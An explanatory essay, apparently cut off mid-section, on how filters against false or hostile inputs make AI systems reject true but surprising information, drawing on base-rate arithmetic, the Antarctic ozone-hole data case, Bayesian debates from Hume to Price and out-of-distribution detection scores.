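# When filters against false or hostile inputs make AI systems reject true but surprising information

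## How a guard against false inputs comes to reject true ones

AI systems read a lot of text that nobody has checked, such as web pages, uploaded files, search results and messages from strangers. Some of it is wrong, and some comes from people who want to mislead the system. Developers therefore use screens. A screen here means any step that lets an input through or holds it back, such as a separate program that flags odd-looking requests or a rule that drops documents that disagree with the rest. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its tendency to stick with what it learned in training can also act as a screen. All these screens stop false and hostile material, but they also stop some true material, and a disproportionate share of that is information nobody expected.

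### Four outcomes and a count

A screen that accepts or rejects inputs can make two kinds of error. *False rejection* means discarding or disbelieving a true input. Researchers who work on filters usually call this a false positive, because the filter has raised an alarm when it shouldn't have. *False acceptance* means admitting or believing a false or hostile input, which they call a miss or a false negative.

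Take a screen that catches 95% of false inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. That sounds like a good screen. Now run 10,000 inputs through it, of which 1% are false:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| True inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 inputs that the screen rejects, 495 (84%) are true, even though the screen is working properly. The cause is the *base rate*, the share of inputs that are false before screening. True inputs outnumber false ones here by 99 to 1, so the screen rejects more true inputs than false ones, even though it rejects only a small share of the true ones and nearly all of the false ones. At these error rates, 5% of the inputs would have to be false for the rejected inputs to be half true and half false.

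The screen reduces the share of false inputs from one in 100 to about one in 1,900 among those it accepts. Whether this is worth rejecting 495 true inputs depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It may well be if a single hostile document could make an AI agent send money to a thief, but it probably isn't if the system only answers trivia questions.

Most screens score each input and reject those that reach a chosen score, the *threshold*. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a more lenient setting rejects only 1% of true inputs but catches only 80% of false ones. The screen would reject 99 true inputs instead of 495 and accept 20 false ones instead of 5. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores separate true inputs from false ones perfectly.

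Some screens also attach a probability to their verdicts, so it matters how well they are *calibrated*, meaning how closely their stated confidence matches the actual frequency. When a well-calibrated system assigns claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them are true. A screen that is well calibrated in one setting can be poorly calibrated in another. If developers tested the screen above on a collection of 10,000 inputs, half of them false, it would reject 4,750 false inputs and 250 true ones, and they could fairly label each alarm "95% likely to be false". On the stream in the table, where false inputs are rare, only 16% of the same screen's alarms are right, so the label is badly wrong.

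### Why surprising truths are over-represented

The 5% is an average over all true inputs, and some are more likely to be rejected than others. A screen can't check truth directly, so it measures a stand-in, such as how closely the input resembles earlier inputs, whether other documents agree with it, who published it, or whether it fits what the model learned. These stand-ins are useful because most inputs that look wrong in these ways are wrong. For example, a thermometer that reads 70 °C in a bedroom is almost certainly broken. But a true claim can look wrong in the same ways when it is surprising, meaning that its *prior*, the probability a reader would give it before seeing the report, is low.

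Suppose 990 of the 9,900 true inputs are surprising and the other 8,910 are ordinary. If the screen rejects 1% of the ordinary truths and 41% of the surprising ones, it rejects about 89 ordinary truths and 406 surprising ones, or 495 in all. The average rejection rate for true inputs is still 5%, but surprising truths make up 82% of the wrongly rejected inputs and only a tenth of the true ones. A developer who tested this screen only on ordinary documents would measure a false-rejection rate of 1%.

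Surprising claims are false more often than ordinary ones, so a reader should require more evidence for them. Bayes' rule, the subject of the next section, determines how much more. But a filter that rejects surprising claims outright leaves no chance to gather that evidence, and it tends to discard the most informative inputs. Losing the tenth report that a bridge is open does no harm, but the first report that it has closed may be the only one. When the world changes abruptly, more of the true inputs look strange, so the filter wrongly rejects a larger share of them just when the system's old assumptions have become unreliable.

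### How information reaches a language model

During training, text adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state after training without being given a document. That knowledge stops at a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. Anything newer has to arrive in the prompt, the text that the model receives when someone uses it. The user may type the information in, or a search program may fetch it. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the search program finds passages related to the question in a document collection or on the web and adds them to the prompt before the model answers.

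Developers usually state a model's training cutoff as a single date, but its knowledge doesn't end sharply there. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the stated date may cover only the main body of training text, while preference data that developers collect from users later leaks a little information about the following months. The date a model gives when asked is even less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared developers' dates with the models' own answers and with measured boundaries. For Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic stated August 2023 and the model answered 2021. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated January 2025 and the model answered April 2024, while the test found two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024.

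Anthropic now publishes separate dates for training data and for reliable knowledge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these are July 2025 and February 2025, according to *FinCutBench* (2026), which measured ten models on financial knowledge. The benchmark also found the boundary of the model's knowledge in February. The model does not know the last five months of its training data well, presumably because few web pages had covered them when collection stopped. A model's facts also do not all stop at the same date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked small models whose data ended around 2023 about 18 recurring facts, each in three phrasings, and the answers did not point clearly to a single year.

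So a model can assign a low probability to a true event simply because it happened near or after the training cutoff. This is the background to the cases of chatbots denying real events, which a later section covers.

An imaginary example shows where the screens operate along these routes. A health agency withdraws a drug that doctors have prescribed for forty years, and on the first day only one regional news site accurately reports the withdrawal.

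Before training, developers filter out pages that look like spam or error, and they try to remove *poisoning*, false documents planted where a system will train on them or retrieve them. A regional site's report that a common drug has been withdrawn can resemble any of these because it contradicts thousands of other pages. If the report arrives after training, in a prompt or a retrieved page, an input detector may flag it as unlike the text its builders had collected. Next, a retrieval filter may compare the retrieved documents with one another. If nine older pages recommend the drug and one announces its withdrawal, a consensus filter, which removes documents that disagree with most of the others, removes the announcement. A system that weights documents by *source reliability*, the probability that a given source is right when it makes a claim, might keep the page but give it little weight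 because the site has no track record. Even if the page reaches the model, the model may ignore it and answer from its parametric knowledge, which reflects forty years of the drug being prescribed.

Few systems use all of these screens, but the losses accumulate in those that use several. If five screens each wrongly reject 5% of true inputs, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject about 23% of true inputs (1 − 0.95⁵). The mistakes in the drug example are not independent, because the same oddness sets off each screen. The overall loss is then smaller than 23%, but surprising reports make up a larger share of it.

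### The ozone readings of 1983

People ran into this problem with automatic screens long before language models, and the most famous case is the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. By 1984, the ozone layer above their station at Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, but NASA had announced no such decline.

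The popular explanation is that software threw the low values away. The Lawrence Hall of Science's school text *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives this version, in which NASA scientists had programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values in their stored data only after the British paper appeared.

The Antarctic ozone hole lay outside the expected range. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, the NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall that models of the time predicted a global decline of about 1% per decade. The satellite's processing program converted ultraviolet readings into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, with ozone totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (A hundred Dobson units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure and 0 °C.) Far outside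 that range, the program had no suitable profile to compare a reading with, so its results were unreliable.

Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's ozone processing team, described how the software handled such readings in a letter that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be faulty. The software flagged amounts below 180 units as possible errors, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983, but it kept the flagged values. McPeters blamed the story that the data had been discarded on a wrong answer given on the television programme *NOVA* by a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing.

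The flags even helped draw attention to the low readings, because the number of "ozone too low" flags jumped when the team processed the data for October 1983. Slow computers had put the processing about nine months behind, so this happened only in the middle of 1984 (accounts of the month range from June to August). The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but ruled that out. Then they compared its readings with the only ground data they had for that October, which came from the South Pole station, a source they had good reason to trust. The station's data showed a normal 300 units, while the satellite's showed less than 180. The station's figures were wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, and scientists later withdrew them. But the figures had passed at the time because they looked normal, and they then counted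 as evidence against the correct satellite readings.

Readings from Halley would have settled the question, but the British did not send them to the archive that NASA consulted. Jonathan Shanklin of the British team had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether the satellite confirmed his low values. The letter went to a group that worked with balloons and rockets, and Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that it reached the satellite team, who had not yet processed that season's data. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new data, which agreed with the satellite. By December the team was confident that the hole was real, according to Hansen's interview with Bhartia, *Discovering the ozone hole* (2012). They submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, but the British paper came out three months before the conference.

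Much of this comes from NASA scientists defending their own record years later. Joe Farman, who led the British work, was more critical in an oral-history interview, which a reader quotes in a comment under Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017). Farman said that NASA was flagging about 70% of one October's data while nobody looked, though he granted that NASA deleted nothing and knew of the low values before May 1985. Schmidt also posted a conference summary from December 1984, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory and is hard to reconcile with the version in which NASA went back to its data only after reading the British paper. Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often told the popular version, now calls it mostly true and attributes the delay to poor communication between separate groups. That seems about right, but the program did reject true readings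 on a large scale, and the team could recover them only because it had kept them and somebody noticed how many there were.

The researchers taking measurements on the ground also hesitated. In the American Institute of Physics' interview *Jon Shanklin* (1999), Shanklin recalls noticing low October values in the late 1970s. Farman was unconvinced at first because October ozone varied erratically with the timing of the spring warming, and the team had expected any real change to show most clearly in the southern autumn. Shanklin did not write up the decline until November 1984. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had presented low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in Greece that year. According to another reader's comment beneath Schmidt's article, the other participants told Chubachi to go home and check the instrument.

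## What a surprising report should do to a belief and to trust in its source

Under Bayes' rule, how far an unexpected report should move a belief depends on how probable the claim was beforehand and how much more often such a report appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

### One report and then another

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. The rule is then:

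posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it arrives. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

In the drug withdrawal example, suppose that regulators withdraw a drug like this one in 1 week out of 10,000, and that a local news site would report a real withdrawal with probability 0.9. In weeks without a withdrawal, the site still reports one with probability 1 in 1,000, because somebody misreads a notice or falls for a hoax. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.001, or 900, so the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 become 900 to 9,999, a probability of about 8%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Over ten million weeks, the site would report 900 of the 1,000 real withdrawals and publish about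 10,000 false reports, so about 900 in 10,900 of its withdrawal reports would be true.

If false reports of this withdrawal are rarer, at 1 in 100,000, the likelihood ratio is 90,000 and belief rises to 90%. The prior and the site's coverage of real withdrawals haven't changed, so the claim went from probably false to probably true only because false reports of it are rarer.

Even the weaker report multiplied the probability of a withdrawal by more than 800. Evidence can greatly raise the probability of a claim without making the claim more likely than not, as McGrew points out in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*. It's easy to confuse the two and disregard a report entirely because it fails to convince.

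That mistake matters most when more evidence comes in. Suppose a second site with the same error rates investigates independently and also reports the withdrawal. The odds go up by another factor of 900, and belief reaches about 99%. A reader who had discarded the first report would still be at 1 in 10,000 when the second arrived, and would get only to 8%. A filter that judges each document without any record of earlier ones always starts over in this way, so it could reject a hundred independent reports of the same true event.

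The second report raises belief this much only if it is independent of the first. If the second site always copies the first, its page appears whether or not the withdrawal happened, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the second report. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the second site copies whatever the first printed. If the first report is false, the second now appears with probability about 0.101 instead of 0.001. Its likelihood ratio falls from 900 to about 9, and the two reports together bring belief to about 45% instead of 99%.

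### Hume's prince and Price's lottery

In his essay "Of Miracles" (1748), the philosopher David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He argued that we trust witnesses because experience has shown that they are usually right. But experience also counts against events we have seldom or never seen, so when a witness reports one, we have to weigh our experience of witnesses against our experience of such events. All our experience of nature counts against a miracle, which Hume defined as a violation of a law of nature. He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened.

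But people sometimes report new things that are real. Hume's example was an Indian prince who had never been anywhere cold and refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume held that the prince "reasoned justly" and that convincing him would take very strong testimony. According to Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*, Hume added the prince to the essay in the 1750 edition and later wrote a footnote to explain why ice was extraordinary but not miraculous. In it, Hume argues that people in Sumatra can't be sure what water does in a Russian winter because they have seen it only in their own climate.

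Earman doesn't think this rescues Hume. If uniform experience makes a law certain, then an exception has a probability of zero, and zero odds stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. No number of travellers could then convince the prince. Scientists don't reason like this. Physicists have never seen a proton decay, but they still spend money looking. Earman adds that the prince must have seen vapour condense and molten metal harden, which should have given frozen water some probability. A filter may therefore start with a very low prior for a surprising claim, but it should never start with zero, because no later evidence could raise it.

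Richard Price, the Welsh minister who prepared Bayes' work for publication, raised another objection to Hume, that we routinely believe extremely improbable things on slight testimony. In the standard illustration, you hold ticket 4217 in a lottery of 10,000 tickets, and a newspaper that gets the winning number right 90% of the time prints 4217. The probability of an error is 10%, while the prior probability that you would win was only 0.01%. On the natural reading of Hume's rule, you shouldn't believe the newspaper, but almost everyone would, and they would be right.

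The odds form shows why. If 4217 won, the newspaper prints it with probability 0.9. If 4217 lost, the newspaper prints it only if it makes an error and happens to pick 4217 from the 9,999 possible wrong numbers, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000. These are the same figures as for the drug when false reports were rare, so the result is again 90%.

Price went too far, though, in holding that a witness who is wrong once in ten times would "communicate its own probability to every event", however improbable. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not the person is ill. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, so it raises the person's probability of being ill only to about 0.09%. The newspaper and the test have the same error rate and the priors are equal, but the newspaper's report is 90% likely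 to be true and the positive test result less than 0.1%. This is because the newspaper's errors are spread over 9,999 numbers, so very few of them give yours, whereas every error the test makes about a healthy person is a positive result.

Millican, in *Weighing Up Hume’s ‘Of Miracles’*, argues that Hume and Price both wrongly assumed that a given kind of testimony has the same strength whatever event it reports. Owen (1987), in *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities*, reads their dispute as one about base rates. Owen distinguishes the reliability of a witness, the probability that the witness reports an event if it happened, from the credibility of the testimony, the probability that the event happened given the report. Price confused the two. Hume saw that the event's prior probability has to be taken into account, but overlooked how many different errors a witness can make.

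Millican repairs Hume's rule by replacing the witness's general error rate with the probability of a false report of the particular event. Testimony can then make an improbable event more likely than not only if such a false report would be even less probable than the event itself. For the drug withdrawal, the break-even point is a false report in about 1 week out of 11,000. Earman is less generous to Hume's original rule. He thinks its most sensible reading is just the truism that testimony makes a miracle credible when it makes the miracle more likely than not. On either view, the useful quantity is the probability of that particular false report, so a developer who knows only that a source is right 90% of the time can't yet judge its most surprising claim.

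### Claims that attract false reports

Hume's defenders still have a point from the second half of his essay. Hume wrote that people enjoy surprise and wonder, that they like passing on stories that evoke these feelings, and that some will lie for a cause they think holy. False reports of miracles are therefore much more common than they would be if they came only from random error.

Suppose you hear about the lottery win from the ticket's holder instead of the newspaper, and that 1 in 1,000 losing holders would pretend to have won. Among 10,000 holders, there are about ten pretenders and one winner. If the winner tells people with probability 0.9, a holder who claims to have won is telling the truth only about 8% of the time. The prior probability of the win is the same as before, but the holder, unlike the newspaper's clerk, has a reason to pick that number.

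Earman accepts this reasoning but complains that nobody in the eighteenth century disputed it. It calls for investigating each case rather than making a general argument against miracles. Millican thinks that in practice a convincing case for something that improbable would need several witnesses, each known to be reliable and independent of the others. Independence is the harder condition to meet when the witnesses follow the same religion.

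Reports of two equally improbable events can deserve very different levels of belief. A famous actor's death today may be about as improbable as a change today to the number of a particular bus route. But the report about the bus deserves far more belief, because hoaxers often invent celebrity deaths and hardly anyone invents changes to bus routes. A filter that scores only how unexpected a claim is would treat the two reports alike.

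Attackers make the difference larger, because they choose which false claim to plant. Suppose there is a 1% chance that whoever holds ticket 4217 has broken into the newspaper's computer and will print that number whatever the result. The newspaper's overall accuracy falls only from 90% to about 89%, but the chance that it prints 4217 when that ticket lost rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio falls from 90,000 to about 90, and belief in the win falls from 90% to below 1%. So a source can be accurate on average and still deserve very little trust on a claim that somebody had a reason to fake. An attacker can also publish the same claim on twenty websites, but those pages together count as only one report.

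Honest people bear this loss too, since a holder of 4217 who really did win is now in the same position as the thief. Someone who wants a true report rejected can therefore plant enough similar fakes to make it reasonable to doubt the real one, without having to remove it.

### From a probability to a decision

A probability doesn't settle what to do. Accepting a claim that has probability *p* is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting the claim has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

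*p* > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

Suppose a chatbot answers patients' questions about medicines. If it wrongly passes on the report of a withdrawal, the patient makes an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, which we can count as a harm of 1. If it wrongly ignores the report, the patient keeps taking a dangerous drug, which we can count as a harm of 20. The threshold for passing on the report is then 1/21, or about 5%, so at a belief of 8% the chatbot should warn the patient and say that the report is unconfirmed, even though the withdrawal probably didn't happen. Now take an AI agent that would move a customer's savings because of a message, where wrongly accepting the message does 99 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. The threshold is 99%, so even evidence as strong as the two independent reports in the drug example, which bring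 belief to 98.8%, would fall just short.

The rule also shows how much evidence a surprising claim needs. The posterior odds must exceed the harm of a false acceptance divided by the harm of a false rejection. If both errors are equally harmful, a claim with even prior odds needs a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, while a claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs one of about 10,000, which a good enough report can provide.

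Accepting and rejecting aren't the only choices. A system can also abstain, which means that it declines to answer, passes the matter to a person or looks for another source. Abstention costs something too, in time or in missed help. It is the best choice when it costs less than either alternative, which happens when *p* lies between

cost of abstaining / cost of false rejection

and

1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of false acceptance).

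Suppose either error carries a loss of 20 and checking carries a loss of 1. The system should then reject a report if its probability of being true is below 5%, accept it if that probability is above 95%, and check everything in between. Without the option to check, it would reject the report at 8% and accept the one at 90%. With that option, it would check both, and the second independent report would raise the probability of the first from 8% to 99%, which is high enough to accept. The middle range disappears if the loss from checking is 10 or more. Surprising reports gain the most when checking carries a small loss, because an unexpected claim with decent evidence tends to fall in the middle range.

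### Learning how far to trust a source

All these calculations assume the reader knows how often a source makes false reports. Usually nobody knows this, so the reader has to judge the source's reliability and the truth of its report together.

The safest way to judge a source's reliability is to check its earlier claims against what turned out to be true. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call this *outcome-based* updating. Manufacturers measure the accuracy of a pregnancy test this way. They try it on many women, wait until it is clear who is pregnant, and count the correct and incorrect results. The count doesn't have to be precise if there is plenty of independent evidence. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, note that beliefs still converge on the truth when people misjudge the quality of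 their evidence, provided they are right about which side each piece supports.

But many sources have no such record. A witness in a murder trial usually testifies about one event, and the court may never learn for certain what happened. Even when we can check a source against outcomes, we need a reason to trust our observations of those outcomes. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) points out that this threatens an endless regress, though in practice a birth settles well enough whether someone was pregnant. NASA's ozone team ran into this problem when it checked the satellite's readings against those of the South Pole station, which were wrong.

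When people can't check a source's claims against outcomes, they use *expectation-based* updating, which means they trust the source less because it said something they didn't expect. If a stranger tells you the Earth is flat, you may become very slightly more inclined to believe it, but mostly you trust the stranger less.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave this idea a simple mathematical form, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) set out in *Formal models of source reliability*. A source is either perfectly reliable or guesses by tossing a coin, and the listener doesn't know which. Suppose the listener thinks that the two are equally likely and gives a claim a prior of 10%. Now imagine 400 such situations, 200 with a reliable source and 200 with a guesser. The source asserts the claim in 120 of them:

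| | Claim is true | Claim is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reliable source asserts it | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A guesser asserts it | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All assertions | 30 | 90 | 120 |

The claim is true in 30 of the 120 cases, so belief in it rises from 10% to 25%. The source is reliable in 20 of them, so trust in it falls from 50% to about 17%. The listener can consistently believe the claim more and trust the source less after the same report.

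A system can easily count the report twice by mistake. It might first lower its trust in the source to 17% because the claim is strange, then use that lower score to decide how much to believe the same claim. In the model, that gives a belief of about 13% instead of 25%, because the low prior counts once against the claim directly and again through the source's score. Repeating the procedure would push belief further back towards 10%, where it would be without the report. A retrieval system that scores websites by how well they agree with other pages (a later section describes some) can make this mistake if it lowers a site's score for an odd page and then ranks that page by the new score.

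### Why content is evidence about a source

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that when testimony is improbable enough, that alone is reason to doubt the witness and dismiss the story. He imagined a man called Henry who keeps telling his friends about chance meetings with celebrities. Henry says he found Woody Allen in a bookshop, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a plane and got stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford. Each story is believable on its own, but after a dozen, nobody believes any of them. Fogelin applied the same reasoning to reports of miracles.

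McGrew agrees about Henry but disagrees with the conclusion. In her calculation, the prior probability is 1% for each meeting and 1% for Henry being an extravagant liar. Henry tells a given story with probability 0.8 if it happened or if he is a liar, and never tells it otherwise. After one story, the probability that it happened and the probability that Henry is a liar have both risen to just over 50%. The second story raises the probability that Henry is a liar to about 99%, and the probability that the first meeting took place falls back to about 2%. After the third, Henry is almost certainly a liar, and each meeting is barely more probable than it was before he told any stories.

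The reason is that a single fact about Henry explains all his stories, while each meeting explains only one. McGrew compares this with lotteries. Someone who wins three separate lotteries of 100 tickets each is more likely to have cheated than someone who wins one lottery of a million tickets, although the two results are equally improbable if the draws are fair. So a run of unrelated and improbable claims is strong evidence against a source, but a single surprising claim isn't, however improbable it is. A filter that bans a site after one astonishing report treats that report as if it were a run of them.

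People judge sources by what they say. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants short scenarios in which a source made an expected or an unexpected claim. For example, a nurse or a drug addict might say that the best remedy for a bad cough is plenty to drink, or Valium. Participants trusted a source more after an expected claim and less after an unexpected one, and how much a claim changed their beliefs depended on how reliable they thought the source was. A later section covers comparable tests on language models.

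### When early errors stick

So it's reasonable for a report's content to affect trust in its source. This gets harder when a source makes several reports, because belief in the claim and trust in the source are then linked. In the table, the claim is true in every case where the source is reliable. A listener who remembers only that the claim is 25% likely to be true and the source is 17% likely to be reliable has lost that link.

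Suppose the source investigates the question afresh and makes the same claim. A guesser has to toss heads a second time, so the 100 guesser cases shrink to 50, while all 20 reliable cases remain. The claim is true in 25 of the remaining 70 cases, or 36%, and the source is reliable in 20, or 29%. Trust goes back up because a reliable source is more likely than a guesser to repeat the claim. A listener who remembers only the levels of belief and trust after the first report, and treats them as unrelated, gets a belief of 32% and wrongly lowers trust again, to 9%.

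Merdes and colleagues consider the full calculation correct. Unlike the shortcut, it gives the same answer whatever order the reports arrive in. But they doubt that people could carry it out, since it means remembering every report and starting again from the original beliefs each time. They also object that the listener's first guess about the source keeps mattering, however many reports come in. That criticism is fair when everything the source says concerns one claim that nobody can check, but it is weaker in cases like Henry's, where earlier stories change how much weight a later one carries.

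Hahn and colleagues used simulations to test the philosopher Erik Olsson's version of the shortcut. In his model, the listener can see a source as anything from always right, through guessing, to always wrong. If trust falls below 50%, the listener takes each statement as evidence for its opposite. A simulated listener heard ten reports from one source on whether a single claim was true. It began with no opinion on the claim and expected the source to be right about two times out of three. After each report it revised both its belief and its trust. Hahn and colleagues varied the source's real accuracy from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, ran each setting 1,000 times and measured how far the final beliefs were from the truth. For comparison, another listener assumed throughout that the source was right 66% of the time.

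Merdes and colleagues report that the listener that revised its trust in the source based on its expectations was about as accurate as the one that didn't, and von Sydow and colleagues report that it did slightly worse when sources were fairly good. It also failed to detect a consistent liar, although the model allows for one. The listener starts out trusting the source, so the first lies shift its belief. Later lies then match what it expects, which makes the liar look dependable.

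Hahn and colleagues then gave the listeners better background knowledge by setting their initial belief to the claim's true base rate. The listener that revised its trust now judged sources more accurately and handled unreliable ones better. But when the base rate was very high or very low and the source was good, it did worse than the listener with fixed trust, and worse than it had done without the background knowledge. Merdes and colleagues explain that its expectations were so strong that it practically ignored the reports. This is a very pure case of false rejection, because the listener dismissed true reports of exceptions even though its prior was correct and its source was accurate.

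The order of the reports also matters if the listener revises its trust in the source. In a short calculation with Olsson's rules, a listener starts at 50% and hears three reports that the claim is false, then three that it is true. With fixed trust, it ends back at 50%. If it revises its trust, it ends at about 44%, because the first three reports led it to expect that the claim was false, so the later three looked like the source's mistakes. In the opposite order, it ends at about 56%.

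Over longer periods, distrust of accurate reports can become permanent. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated groups of 50 listeners over 50 rounds, with a claim that was always true. In each round, each listener had a 10% chance of receiving evidence, and those who became more than 80% confident sometimes told their neighbours. When the evidence was right only 66% of the time, groups that talked and revised their trust moved towards the truth fastest, but groups with fixed trust later overtook them. Some of the groups that revised their trust split into two camps and stayed that way. Listeners whom early evidence had misled came to distrust the accurate reports, and once their trust fell below 50%, each accurate report pushed them further from the truth.

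Beliefs recovered more easily when the evidence was better. When it was 90% accurate, all the groups approached the truth, and those that revised their trust got there sooner. At 66%, some groups brought their misled members back and others didn't, apparently by chance. A listener who works alone and keeps its trust fixed above 50% is slow, but von Sydow and colleagues argue that it must eventually reach the truth, because its beliefs can't change how it reads the next report. They disagreed among themselves about how to weigh this against speed. A listener may not have time to converge if the claim is urgent, such as a report of a tiger in the forest.

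Larger simulations gave similar results. Hahn and colleagues compared networks of 30, 60 and 90 simulated listeners with no motive except accuracy. They found that revising trust made little difference to average accuracy but increased polarisation, meaning that some members of a group ended up almost certain that the claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. Communication also increased polarisation, more so in larger networks. Listeners with fixed trust who didn't communicate never polarised.

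Such splits can also happen without the shortcut. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that two people who do the full calculation correctly can move apart on the same mixed evidence if they initially trusted the sources to different degrees, even when they began with the same opinion on the question.

Checked facts break the circle because they don't depend on what the listener already believes. Suppose ten earlier claims by the source in the table have turned out to be true, and a guesser would have had an even chance on each. A guesser gets all ten right about once in 1,000 tries, so trust starts at 99.9% instead of 50%. The same surprising claim then raises belief from 10% to more than 99% and hardly changes trust in the source. (In the model, reliable sources never err, so a real source would deserve less trust than this.) The ten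 claims have to be ones that a bad source could have got wrong. An attacker can produce ten correct statements about the capitals of Europe in a minute, so a record like that would leave trust at 50% and belief in the surprising claim at 25%.

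## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and what their scores measure

When a system can't check a claim or its source, it can still check whether the input looks like earlier ones. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. A distribution is the pattern that a set of data follows, and an input is out-of-distribution when it doesn't follow the pattern of the model's training data.

A detector scores each input, usually giving higher scores to inputs that look more familiar. Its developers run it on familiar inputs and set a threshold that most of them, typically 95%, pass. The detector then rejects any input that scores below the threshold. NASA's ozone software similarly flagged readings below 180 Dobson units, though it kept them. The method is popular because it needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody could collect in full, but it does not check whether an input is true.

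Most experiments use images because the test is easy to set up. Researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, on photographs of some kinds of objects and then show it photographs of other kinds.

### Four scores

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The *softmax* function turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

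*p*(class *k* | *x*) = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any class, called the *maximum softmax probability*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a picture only a 51% probability of being a cat, the picture may show something else. They warned that this probability is a misleading measure of confidence on its own, though it is still useful for ranking inputs.

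Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the top class 99.95%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4, although the second input produced a weaker response for every class. The *energy score* also takes the size of the logits into account:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ / *T*)

With the constant *T* set to 1, the two energies are about −10 and −5. Higher energy indicates a less familiar input. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example in which a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had almost the same softmax scores, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

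A third kind of score uses the network's *features*, the list of numbers into which it converts an image just before it computes the logits. The common *Mahalanobis* score measures the distance to the nearest class:

*s*(*x*) = −min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − μ_c) *C*⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here *e*(*x*) is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average list for class *c*, and *C* describes how the features vary in the training data. A deviation counts for more in directions where the training data hardly vary.

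The last score is likelihood. A *generative* model learns the pattern of the inputs themselves instead of their labels, so it can assign a probability to a whole input. Language models do this by giving each token, a word or part of a word, a probability based on the tokens before it. *Perplexity* summarises these probabilities over a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

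If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The higher the perplexity, the stranger the text looks to the model.

### How researchers grade a detector

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1 and random scoring gets 0.5. Many papers multiply the figure by 100.

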